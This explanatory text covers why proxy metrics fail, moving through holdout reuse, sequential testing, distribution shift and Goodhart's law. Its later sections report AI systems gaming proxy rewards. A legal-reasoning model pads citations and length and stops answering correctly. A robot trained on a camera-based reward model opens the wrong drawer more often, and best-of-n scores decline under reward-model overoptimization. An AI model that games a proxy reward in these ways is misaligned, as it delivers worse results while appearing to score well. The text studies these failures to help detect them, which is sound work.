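Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, allows a cleaner comparison because contestants see their scores on a public holdout throughout, while a private holdout that they cannot query decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined more than 100 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Most of the exceptions had small test sets, or public and private data that differed.

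Part of the explanation is the size of the test set. With ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the standard error of a model's accuracy is about 0.2 points, so picking the best of many models gains little from chance. By contrast, a Sharpe ratio from five years of returns has a standard error of about 0.45, which is as large as many differences that investors care about. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) adds that image models make many of the same mistakes, so testing a thousand of them amounts to far fewer than a thousand independent trials. Developers also want models that work, and they rarely try to extract the labels.

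Studies of language tasks found similar results. John Miller and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, wrote new questions for SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia, and found no sign of adaptive overfitting after years of reuse. But when Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote about 1,200 problems to match an older set called GSM8K, some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, though the strongest models of the time showed little drop. Models more likely to reproduce the old problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests that some had been trained on those problems, a different fault from choosing models by their scores.

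### Boundaries for repeated looks

The simplest way to correct for repeated looks at the results is to use a stricter significance threshold at every look. James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* reports that, with ten looks, a threshold of 1.07% at each keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. McPherson also advised researchers to fix the number and timing of the looks in the protocol.

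A group-sequential test divides the data into planned batches and sets a boundary for the test statistic after each one. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 version, for five equal batches, stops at look k if

|Z| > 2.04 × √(5/k)

| Look | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold throughout | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| O'Brien and Fleming | 4.56 | 3.23 | 2.63 | 2.28 | 2.04 |

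Both rows give an overall false positive rate of 5%. O'Brien and Fleming's rule makes it very hard to stop early, but a trial that runs to the end needs a sample only about 3% bigger than a single test would need for the same 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The constant threshold needs one 23% bigger. Under either rule, trials that stop early still exaggerate the effect. The threshold of 2.80 in the example above came from the two-look version of O'Brien and Fleming's rule.

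Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff (2024), in *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance*, propose requiring significance at several looks at the data, which allows a looser threshold at each. If each of K looks has a false positive rate of a, the average number of false positives is K × a, so the chance of at least m of them is no more than K × a/m. To keep the overall false positive rate at or below 5% by this bound, someone who takes ten looks can test at 2.5% each time if they require five significant results, but only at 0.5% if they require one.

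Confidence sequences remove the need to plan the looks at all. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each observation, that all contain the true value at once with a probability of at least 95%. For normally distributed observations with a standard deviation of 1, a version that goes back to Herbert Robbins is

mean ± √[ (n + r) × ln( (n + r) / (r × α²) ) ] / n

where n is the number of observations so far, α is 0.05 and r is a positive number chosen in advance, which determines where the intervals are tightest.

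The proof uses a gambler who bets at fair odds against a proposed value of the mean. If that value is correct, the chance that the gambler's money ever grows to 20 times the initial stake is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. The interval contains every value against which the gambler's money has not grown 20-fold. An analyst can therefore stop or extend the test at any time.

This freedom requires more data. With r = 100 and 1,000 observations, the sequence's interval is the mean ± 0.096, while an ordinary interval for a single look is the mean ± 0.062. The sequence needs about 2,500 observations to become that narrow. But if the effect is large, the analyst may be able to stop long before a fixed test would end.

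### Thresholdout and the Ladder

For reused holdouts, the repair is to reveal less. Dwork and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst never sees the holdout and sends each question, such as a model's accuracy, to a program that computes the answer on both the training data and the holdout:

- if |training score − holdout score| < T + noise, return the training score
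- otherwise, return the holdout score + noise

T is a tolerance set in advance, and the program draws fresh random noise each time. When the two scores agree, the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout. Each disagreement reveals a little about it and uses up part of a fixed budget. The program stops returning results when the budget runs out, so analysts who seldom overfit can use the holdout the longest.

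Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder (2015) for competition leaderboards. It publishes a new score only if the submission clearly beats the contestant's previous best:

- if new score > best score + η, publish the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, and make it the best score
- otherwise, publish the old best score again

With a step η of 2 points, the 1,000 random guesses would reveal almost nothing. Once the best score is 50%, a guess must score four standard errors above average to change it, which happens about once in 30,000 tries. But a real improvement of one point would also go unreported. The Ladder's guaranteed error bound grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions, but halving it takes roughly eight times as much holdout data.

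Like the corrections for trying many candidates, all these methods control error only for the regime the data came from. The question-answering models that John Miller and colleagues tested did well on new Wikipedia passages, but their scores fell by an average of 17 points on Amazon product reviews.

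## When outside conditions change after the test

A proxy can fail a year after its test because the world has changed, even if the evaluator fixed the dates in advance, tested only that proxy, waited for delayed effects and looked at the results only once. Rossi (2019), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, gives an example from forecasts of American inflation. Both the Federal Reserve and a survey of professional forecasters predicted too little inflation between 1970 and 1980, while oil prices repeatedly rose unpredictably, and too much for two decades afterward. Someone who measured the bias in 1980 and corrected for it would have made the later forecasts worse. Because the errors have opposite signs, they also partly cancel in an average over all thirty years.

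### Breaks, drift and recurring regimes

A sudden break is a lasting change from one regime to another. In gradual drift, the relation between proxy and goal changes a little each year, so no single date separates the old regime from the new. Recurring regimes, such as booms and slumps, come and go.

All three can produce the same average. In this example, the effect is the change in the goal when someone raises the proxy by 1.

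| Pattern | Effect in years 1 to 10 | Ten-year average | Effect in year 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden break | 1 in years 1 to 8, then −2 | 0.4 | −2 |
| Gradual drift | falls by 0.2 a year, from 1.3 to −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.7 |
| Recurring regimes | −2 in years 3 and 7, otherwise 1 | 0.4 | 1 or −2 |

After the break, the average mixes the current effect with the old one. An analyst who keeps adding new years to the pool will get a positive average in year 11, zero in year 12 and a negative average only in year 13. With steady drift, the average equals the effect in the middle of the window, so a ten-year average is about five years out of date. The average reaches zero in year 14, when the current effect is already −1.3.

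When regimes recur, the average accurately predicts the long-run result if each regime keeps its share of the time, but it doesn't match the result in any one year. A bank that recognised each slump in time and stopped pursuing its proxy would average 0.8 a year instead of 0.4.

At the end of year 10, nobody can tell from the first row alone whether the two bad years are a lasting break or a temporary slump. The analyst should discard the first eight years if there has been a break, but those years are the best guide to the recovery if it is only a slump.

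Forecasts also don't always become less accurate when the relation between the proxy and the goal changes. Suppose a forecaster predicts the goal from a proxy with a slope of 1, and the proxy and the remaining noise each have a variance of 1. If the true slope falls to 0.5 but the forecaster still uses 1, the average squared error rises by 0.25. But if the noise variance falls to 0.75 at the same time, the error stays at 1. If instead the slope stays at 1 and the noise variance doubles, the error doubles. Rossi therefore recommends checking how well a model forecasts over time instead of testing whether its parameters have changed. That is good advice for someone who only forecasts. Someone who acts on the proxy also needs to know the slope, because at 0.5 each increase in the proxy raises the goal by half as much as before.

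### How long a window must be to include a rare regime

Suppose a damaging regime has a 10% chance of occurring each year, independently of other years. The chance that a window of n years misses it is 0.9 to the power n. A one-year window misses it nine times in ten, a five-year window 59% of the time and a ten-year window 35% of the time. To have a 90% chance of seeing it at least once, the evaluator needs

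n = ln(0.1) / ln(0.9) = 21.9

or about 22 years. Seeing it at least twice with the same probability takes 38 years. For a regime with a 1% chance each year, even one sighting takes 230.

A decade without the damaging regime is therefore weak evidence of safety. Even if the regime had a 26% chance of occurring each year, ten years would pass without it about 5% of the time.

Bad years are easier to miss when they cluster. Suppose the damaging regime again fills 10% of all years, but each episode lasts five years on average and has the same chance of ending each year. A 22-year window then has a 56% chance of missing the regime entirely, and a window would have to be 99 years long to have a 90% chance of including any of it.

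Records from other countries can add coverage, but less than their number suggests, because slumps often hit many countries at once.

### Training on the outcome, on a proxy or on both

If conditions keep changing, a recent measurement of a proxy may be more useful than an old measurement of the goal. *Learning Under Random Distributional Shifts* (Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler, 2024) studies this trade-off for programmes that use predictions of employment to decide where asylum seekers should live. The goal, Y₂, is the share of their first two years that asylum seekers spend in work, and the proxy, Y₁, is the same share for the first year alone. Both are known for an older group of arrivals, only the proxy is known for a newer group, and neither is known for people arriving today.

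There are three ways to predict Y₂ for today's arrivals from their background characteristics, X:

- The true-outcome approach uses the older group to learn how X predicts Y₂.
- The proxy approach uses the newer group to learn how X predicts Y₁.
- The hybrid uses the older group to learn how X and Y₁ together predict Y₂, estimates Y₂ for the newer group, and then learns how X predicts those estimates.

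Their main theorem assumes that the relation between X and the outcomes shifts at random from one period to the next, that the shifts average zero, and that one shift doesn't predict the next. It also assumes that likelier events shift in a particular, symmetric way. Write κ for the strength of the shift between the older and newer groups. After putting Y₁ on the same scale as Y₂ and leaving out very small terms, the mean squared errors are

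- true outcome: κ × Var(Y₂ | X) + K
- proxy: B + κ × Var(Y₂ − Y₁ | X) + K
- hybrid: κ × Var(Y₂ | X, Y₁) + K

Here each variance is averaged over X, and B is the average squared gap between the expected proxy and the expected goal. K comes from the shift between the newer group and today, which harms all three approaches equally.

Suppose κ is 0.1, B is 0.02, and Y₁ and Y₂ are linearly related, each with a variance of 1 among people with the same characteristics. If their correlation is 0.8, the errors apart from K are 0.10 for the true outcome, 0.06 for the proxy and 0.036 for the hybrid. If the correlation is 0.2, the error for the true outcome is still 0.10, but the proxy's rises to 0.18 and the hybrid's to 0.096. Without any shift, these errors are zero for the true outcome and the hybrid, but still 0.02 for the proxy. The true-outcome approach therefore fails when the shift is strong,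 and the proxy approach fails when the proxy is weak or biased.

The hybrid does at least as well as both, because knowing Y₁ cannot increase the unexplained variance in Y₂. But if the next shift is equally strong, K is 0.10, so even with a perfect proxy the hybrid would remove only half of the true-outcome approach's total error.

A second theorem drops the symmetry assumption but requires the relation between Y₂ and the pair X and Y₁ to stay constant. Neither theorem covers a temporary disruption. If the newer group arrived during a pandemic and conditions then returned to normal, the older group's data would be more useful, and the true-outcome approach could outperform the hybrid. The theory suits lasting changes better than conditions that recur. None of the three approaches would work if a change made all past data useless.

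Bansak and colleagues tested the approaches on asylum seekers in the Netherlands, treating people who arrived between June and August 2018 as today's group. They also weakened the proxy by shuffling Y₁ among half the people, and strengthened the shift by shuffling characteristics among half the earlier arrivals. The table gives mean squared errors, multiplied by 1,000.

| Data | True outcome | Proxy | Hybrid |
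|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 10.1 | 9.4 | 7.5 |
| Weakened proxy | 10.1 | 13.6 | 9.8 |
| Stronger shift | 12.6 | 9.7 | 8.7 |
| Both changes | 12.4 | 13.5 | 12.2 |

On the actual data, the hybrid's error was 20 to 25% lower than the others'. This proxy is unusually favourable because the first year is half of the two-year goal. The errors are measured against the predictions of a model fitted later to all the data, since nobody can observe how a person would have done in every region. The better predictions made less difference to the placements. The hybrid gave the largest estimated gain in employment on the actual data, but the proxy approach came close. With a stronger shift, the proxy approach was slightly ahead, though not significantly.

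### Shuffled tests and rolling origins

Shuffling data before dividing them can hide a change in conditions, as reshuffling blocks of returns can. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) compares shuffled and time-ordered tests of a system that detects attacks on an electricity network. The system sorts half-second stretches of data into normal operation and five kinds of attack. It is scored by macro-F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines missed cases and false alarms for each class, then averages over the classes.

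The detector scored 0.96 in a shuffled test. Neighbouring stretches of a recording are nearly identical, so shuffling puts near-copies of test cases in the training set. Keeping neighbours together in blocks lowered the score to 0.93, though the training set could still include blocks recorded after the test blocks. Training on the first 75% of each recording and testing on the rest gave 0.80.

One such split may be unlucky, so Hoque and colleagues also used rolling-origin evaluation. The analyst trains a model on all data from before a chosen date (the origin), tests it on the next block, then moves the origin forward and repeats. With eight origins, the average score was 0.88, and scores on single blocks ranged from 0.77 to 0.97. Scores tended to fall as the origin moved later, even though the later models had more training data, which suggests drift.

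Test order also affected the choice of model. A neural network that took five successive stretches as input had the best score with shuffled data, 0.99, but fell to 0.87 with rolling origins, behind two simpler models. The recordings last only minutes, so they provide little evidence about drift over months. Each class also has its own recording, so the detector may have learned to recognise recordings instead of attacks.

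With rolling origins, drift appears as a downward trend across blocks and a break as a sudden drop, but only if the change happened within the historical data. Each block provides this evidence only after it has ended and its outcomes are known. If blocks last one year and outcomes take two, a break at the start of a block becomes fully visible three years later. The analyst should report every block, because an average over all of them can hide a change.

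The test should also cover as long a period after the training data as people will use the model without refitting it. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, trained models on data up to each of a series of dates and tested each model on every later period. Their data included school portraits from 1905 to 2013. The models with the highest accuracy within the training period tended to lose accuracy fastest afterwards, because they relied on details that changed with time. These models would have scored best on a test that used held-out portraits from the training years.

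### Two cases where much survived

A useful relation can hold even after a large change in conditions. Fracarolli and Riezler (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard to Beat*, predicted the next day's answers to 45 questions that doctors fill in about intensive-care patients. In one test, the training data ran from June 2016 to October 2019 and the test data from December 2020 to March 2022, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The later patients were much sicker. For example, recorded gastrointestinal dysfunction rose from 26.5% to 53.8%.

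But the share of answers that changed from one day to the next rose only from 3.8% to 3.9%. Copying the previous day's answers was right 96.1% of the time in the pandemic test, compared with 96.2% in a test that divided patients at random. The accuracy of a neural network without this copying rule fell from 93.4% to 92.2%. Fracarolli and Riezler draw no conclusions from the comparison, because it measures a change in the mix of patients more than the passage of time. Doctors could also see their previous answers, which may have kept them stable.

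Dividing the patients by date required care because some came back years later. Assigning patients by their first day would have made the training and test periods overlap by thirteen months, so the researchers dropped 38 patients whose records crossed a boundary.

A proxy can still predict how agents rank when it no longer predicts their scores accurately. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, asked whether an agent's results on a subset of tasks predict its result on the whole benchmark. One benchmark, Terminal-Bench, had 50 agents at its launch in October 2025 and gained 51 more over the next 3.5 months. Ndzomga chose tasks that earlier agents had solved in 30% to 70% of attempts and used them to predict each new agent's rank. The correlation between predicted and actual ranks was 0.975.

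Across eight benchmarks, using the best selection method for each, the rank correlation was 0.95 when the test ignored dates and 0.90 when it took them into account. The share of variation in scores that the subset explained fell further, from 90% to 71%. If all agents gain ten points, their order stays the same but every predicted score is wrong. A subset that works for picking the better of two agents may therefore be unsuitable for deciding whether either is good enough to use.

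The subset is a proxy only for the full benchmark score, which includes the subset's own tasks, so some of the agreement is automatic. The test was also short, at 3.5 months. Ndzomga warns that a sudden jump in agents' ability can make a subset outdated faster than gradual drift does. Once new agents solve nearly all of the selected tasks, those tasks can no longer distinguish stronger agents from weaker ones.

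### Failure to adapt and harder data

When accuracy falls over time, the model may be out of date, or the later cases may be harder for any model. Refitting helps only with the first problem. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, separate the two with a ratio:

accuracy of the old model on later data / accuracy of a model trained on that later data

A ratio near 1 means that retraining would gain little. In one test, models classified students' gender from American school yearbook portraits. A model trained on portraits from around 1970 had an accuracy of about 99% on its own period and 77% on later ones. The ratio of its later accuracy to that of models trained on the later periods was about 90%, so those models must have averaged about 86%. Of the 22 points lost, roughly 13 therefore came from harder data and only 9 from the model being out of date.

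The retrained model is an imperfect benchmark because it will perform poorly if the later period has few training cases, making the old model look better than it should. The ratio also requires labelled data from the later period, so it can be used to explain a decline only after the decline has happened.

Models that start out about equally accurate can last for very different lengths of time. On satellite images, Iovine and colleagues found two models with nearly equal accuracy in their own period, 32.8% and 32.5%. The first kept at least 60% of a retrained model's accuracy for an average of 2.9 years, and the second did so for 5.1 years.

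### Results by regime and tests for forecast breakdown

When regimes recur, the simplest remedy is to report results for each one separately. Rossi cites work by Serena Ng and Jonathan Wright that found that the economic indicators useful in the recession of 2007 to 2009 differed from those useful in normal times, a difference that a single ranking over the whole period would have hidden.

Such a report can cover only regimes that appear in the data and that the analyst can recognise. It is also less precise for rare regimes. With 96 months of boom and 24 of slump, the slump estimate has twice the standard error of the boom estimate. If those 24 months all belong to one slump, they may be of little use for predicting how the metric will do in the next. Results for a regime are available only once someone has dated it, which may be after it has ended.

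A breakdown test doesn't need labelled regimes. Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, define a forecast breakdown as performance after the fitting period that is significantly worse than performance within it. The test subtracts the average loss in the fitting period from each later loss to get a "surprise loss", and computes

t = √n × (average surprise loss) / s

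where n is the number of later forecasts and s is the estimated standard deviation of the losses, adjusted for correlation over time. Even without a change in conditions, a model tends to do better on the data used to fit it, so the analyst may need to correct for this.

The result depends on the split date, when the fitting period ends. Suppose a model's average loss is 1 during five years of fitting and the next eight years, then 2 in the last two years. The average surprise loss (later loss minus the average loss during fitting) over the ten later years is only 0.2, although the loss has doubled. *Testing for Changes in Forecasting Performance* (Perron and Yamamoto, 2018) shows that for some split dates, the test can become less likely to detect a change as the change gets larger. The analyst can try many split dates and use a stricter threshold, as in Rossi and Inoue's tests. This still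 works poorly if performance worsens and then recovers, because any single split mixes good and bad years. Perron and Yamamoto therefore also search for a second date, which allows three periods.

They recommend fitting the model once and leaving it fixed during the test. Regular refitting usually gives better forecasts when conditions change, but makes the change harder to detect because the model adapts to it. A detected change needn't mean the model is bad, since losses also rise when the world becomes noisier.

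These tests can take years to detect a change. Suppose a forecaster has a long stable history and makes one independent forecast per quarter, and the average loss rises by half a standard deviation. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm needs about 25 quarters, or six years, to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Accepting a 20% chance of a false alarm cuts this to about 11 quarters. *A New Approach for Detecting Shifts in Forecast Accuracy* (Chiu, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) argues that the usual thresholds give too little weight to missed breaks, and proposes setting the threshold according to how much harm a missed break would do to a central bank.

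### Stress tests

Analysts can run a stress test without waiting for conditions to change, because they create the change themselves. In the asylum study, for example, shuffled data showed that the proxy approach depends heavily on the link between first-year and two-year employment, before anything had actually weakened that link. But shuffling can only weaken a link, so it would not reveal conditions in which the effect reverses, as it did in the bank's slump.

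The changes can also be too harsh. Hoque and colleagues altered their detector's inputs to mislead it, which lowered its score to 0.34, but a real attacker could not make all of those changes. They then simulated a small electricity network and allowed only changes that were possible in their model of its physics. An optimised attack still cut the detector's score from 0.97 to 0.33.

A stress test can reveal that a proxy metric is vulnerable to a break, drift or a new regime, but only if someone thought to include that change in the test. It doesn't show how likely the change is.

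### Monitoring after deployment

Once a proxy is in use, the operator can monitor its inputs or compare its predictions with outcomes. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) combines both for a credit score, using 1.35 million loans and yearly checks from 2010 to 2018. Its rule does nothing if the inputs have changed little. After a moderate change, it corrects the predicted probabilities if they no longer match the default rate. After a large change, it retrains the model.

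The best versions of this rule kept performance steadier than retraining every year and cut the assumed cost of updates by about 73%, though the score ranked borrowers somewhat less well. However, Rahman and Tabassum chose the thresholds using the same nine years for which they report results, so the advantage may be smaller in new years. Steady performance is also not enough, because a score can be equally bad every year.

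A more serious gap is that the rule never acts when the inputs look normal, so it would not respond to a change in the relation between score and default even if outcomes had clearly worsened. To catch such changes, an operator has to let bad outcomes trigger a response even when the inputs look normal.

Input checks are fast because the data arrive with each application, but they can flag harmless shifts. Outcome checks are slower because they have to wait for loans to be repaid or default. Suppose the relation changes on 1 January and the bank records defaults one year after each loan. The outcomes for that year's loans are complete only at the end of the second year, so the bank lends on the old score for two years before a corrected one takes effect at the start of the third. Monthly checks would give the first complete results after 13 months, but each estimate would use a twelfth of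 the loans and have about 3.5 times the standard error.

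## When optimising the proxy changes its relation to the goal

In all these cases the change came from outside, but using a proxy can also change how it relates to the goal. Suppose a company tests a scoring program by having it pick the better of two draft answers, and readers like its picks. The company then has it pick the best of a thousand. Neither the program nor the readers have changed, but the winning drafts now score far higher than nearly all the drafts in the test. The test covered only low optimisation pressure, which is how strongly someone selects or trains for a high score. A range of pressure is an evaluation window, like a range of dates, and picking from a thousand drafts falls outside the range tested.

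### The proxy as goal plus error

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write a proxy M as the goal G plus an error ξ:

M = G + ξ

We first assume that the error is independent of the goal. If both are normally distributed, this is regressional Goodhart, and stronger selection always helps. Each extra point of M raises the expected value of G by Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)), however high M already is.

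A normal distribution has light tails, so values far from the average are extremely rare. They are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution, which changes what a very high score means. If G and the error are both normal with a variance of 1, a score of 10 most likely comes from a goal value of 5 and an error of 5. If G stays the same but the chance of an error above x falls only as 1/x³, an error above 10 happens once in 1,000 cases, while a goal value above 5 happens about once in 3.5 million. A score of 10 then probably comes from an ordinary option with a huge error.

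As a rough illustration, suppose the proxy equals the goal exactly for 999 in 1,000 options, and a fault adds between 100 and 1,000 points to the proxy score of the other one. The table gives the average goal value of the option with the highest proxy score. In the middle column, faults occur at random. In the right-hand column, faulty options have an average goal value of −2.

| Options to choose from | Faults independent of the goal | Faults in bad options |
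|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.52 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 2.27 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 1.19 | −0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | −2.00 |

A sample of 100 options contains no fault 90% of the time, so a test of that size would usually make the proxy look perfect. If faults are independent, choosing among 10,000 options is no better than choosing at random and much worse than choosing among 100.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "weak Goodhart" for cases where further selection on the proxy is useless and "strong Goodhart" for cases where it is harmful. For example, weak Goodhart occurs when the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the proxy's error is exponentially distributed with a mean of 0.25. The expected goal value rises until the proxy reaches 1, then stays at 0.77 for all higher proxy values.

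For heavier, power-law errors, they suggest a rough limit on selection that depends on the correlation between proxy and goal. With a correlation of 0.9, keeping less than about the top half of the options can be counterproductive, and with 0.99, keeping less than the top 14% can be. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors, much stronger selection is safe at the same correlations, so an evaluator can infer little about how much selection is safe from the correlation without also knowing how heavy the tail of the errors is.

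In the right-hand column of the table, strong selection is worse than a random choice because large errors go with bad options. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study such dependence mathematically. If G and ξ are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, each extra point of M changes the expected goal value by

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The slope can be negative if the error varies more than the goal and tends to be high when the goal is low. But the relation between the proxy and the goal is a straight line, so even a test at low optimisation pressure shows the right slope, given enough data.

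With a heavy-tailed error, the dependence between goal and error can stay hidden until selection is strong. In one of their examples, the goal cannot go below zero and large errors are most likely when the goal is close to zero, so strong selection drives the goal towards zero. If the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x², doubling an already high cut-off for M cuts the average goal value to about a quarter. With a lighter tail, 1/x³, it falls to an eighth, because large errors in this example then go with even lower goal values. So a lighter tail is not always safer when goal and error are dependent.

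### The best of n samples

Developers of language models often use a reward model, a program trained to predict which of two answers people prefer, as a proxy for answer quality. The simplest way to optimise against it is to sample n answers and keep the one with the highest score.

A common measure of how far this moves the output from the original model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If Q(y) is the original probability of an answer y, and P(y) is its probability after optimisation, then

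KL = Σ P(y) × ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The KL divergence is zero if nothing has changed. As OpenAI explains in a post on measuring Goodhart's law, sampling until an answer falls in a chosen set gives a KL divergence of minus the logarithm of that set's original probability. For a set containing the top 1% of answers, this is ln 100, or 4.6.

For the best of n, let u be the share of the original model's answers that score below the winner. The winner's u has density n × u^(n−1), while a random answer's u has density 1. Averaging the logarithm of n × u^(n−1) over winners gives

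KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to the goal as this divergence grows. Human ratings were too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimised against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score for the best of n followed

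true score = d × (a − b × d)

where a and b depend on the proxy. They chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted a test with 60,000.

The true score peaks at d = a/(2b). With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 147 samples to reach. The table compares this curve with one that never falls, 1.44 × (1 − e^(−0.72d)).

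| Samples | d | True score | Curve without a peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.19 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.29 |

A developer who tests up to 16 samples sees only improvement. The gains shrink with each doubling, but they shrink on both curves, which stay within 0.01 of each other over this range. Ordinary measurement noise would make the curves impossible to tell apart.

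Larger proxies and more training data generally gave better gold scores. For reinforcement learning, which trains the model to earn a high proxy score, the fitted curve was d × (a − b × ln d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and its gold score also began to fall at a much larger divergence. A safe limit found with one method therefore doesn't apply to the other. Gao and colleagues used their gold model to define the goal, so their experiments left out failures that occur when human raters prefer an answer that only looks right.

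### Rewards that looked good during testing or training

In *Better Call Reward*, a legal-reasoning model's true reward stayed near zero while its proxy reward rose, but the model's performance got worse. The proxy counted citations, legal terms and words. After training, the share of 320 yes-or-no questions that the model answered correctly fell from 50% to 7%, mostly because it stopped giving an answer in the required form. The true reward was +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, so its average on these questions would have fallen only from about 0.10 to 0.03. The 256-token limit may have cut off many answers, because the model had to put its answer last and the proxy rewarded responses longer than the limit allowed. These results come from a single training run.

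*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied Robometer, a reward model that scores a robot's performance from camera images. Robometer seemed to measure the right thing, since it ranked a successful attempt to open a drawer above a failed one about 85% of the time. Training a robot policy against it in simulation raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer 10.9 points more often. Training on the simulator's own record of whether the task was complete raised success by 13.9 points, with no clear change in wrong-drawer failures.

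Robometer's scores for the policy's attempts before training explain why. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer attempts 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. If a developer maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original policy, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each attempt by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the overall average, as it was for both kinds of drawer opening. For example, if every attempt gets the average score of its group and β is 0.5, successes rise from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, while attempts that achieved little become less common.

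In this case, the harm begins with the first step of optimisation, so stopping earlier reduces the harm but does not prevent it. In a related set-up with stronger selection, wrong-drawer attempts displaced successful ones, and the success rate fell too.

Luo and colleagues turned this calculation into a check that needs 120 to 512 attempts by the untrained policy, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. However, someone must first think of the harmful outcome and label it. In simulation, they also repaired the reward by putting every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original place, then scoring new images of the scene. Training on the repaired reward no longer increased wrong-object failures.

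A more accurate proxy can also be worse to train on. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared AI judges of short stories that reasoned before giving a verdict with judges that answered directly. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a large reference model on a fixed set of stories. But story-writing models trained with the direct judges reached higher peak ratings from that same reference model in seven of eight matched comparisons.

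Which judge looked better also depended on how long training lasted. With a trained reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the writer's rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. An untrained version of the judge was less accurate on the fixed set (60% against 83%), but its writer's rating had reached 542 by the same step. A short run would have favoured the trained judge instead.

The researchers had also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. A limited follow-up with a different reference model was inconclusive. But *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in mathematics and science. All the trained judges improved on their own validation data, but only those trained on the policy's own answers, rather than on other models' answers, brought gains when used to train the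 policy.

### People who react to a measure

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relations estimated under one policy can break down under another, because people change their expectations and plans. Suppose employment rises 0.5% above normal for each percentage point of inflation above what people expected. During the evaluation window, people expect 2% inflation and actual inflation varies around that figure, so the data show 0.5% more employment for each point of inflation. A government relying on these data would expect a lasting 1.5% gain in employment from raising inflation to 5%. Employment does rise by that much at first, but it returns to normal once people come to expect 5%. The rule linking employment to unexpected inflation stayed the same, but it could not be learned from the window's data because expectations did not change during that period.

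In machine learning, performative prediction is the study of predictions that influence what they predict. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term in 2020. Suppose a road takes 50 minutes on average, and an app starts publishing forecasts for it. Some drivers avoid the road when the forecast is long, so the actual time becomes 60 minutes minus half the forecast. If the app forecasts 50 minutes, the drive takes 35. If it then forecasts 35, the drive takes 42.5. As the app keeps updating its forecast to match the latest actual time, the forecast settles at 40 minutes, where it is correct.

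Refitting works here because each extra minute in the forecast changes the actual time by less than a minute. If it changed the actual time by more than a minute, each refit would make the forecast worse. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that repeated refitting converges if the data depend weakly enough on the model. No test on records from before the app's launch could reveal how strongly drivers react to its forecasts.

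Performance drops both when people react to a proxy and when its original test was lucky, so the two can be hard to tell apart afterwards. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, separated them for 97 published predictors of stock returns by comparing three periods: the original study's sample, the gap between the end of that sample and publication, and the time after publication. Compared with the original sample, returns were 26% lower in the second period and 58% lower in the third. On these averages, a predictor that earned 1% a month in the original study would earn 0.74% a month in the second period and 0.42% in the third.

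In the second period, traders could not have read the published article, so the 26% is an estimate of how much luck and selection had inflated the original results. It is an upper bound, because some traders may have found the pattern themselves or seen an early draft. McLean and Pontiff attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who traded on the published findings.

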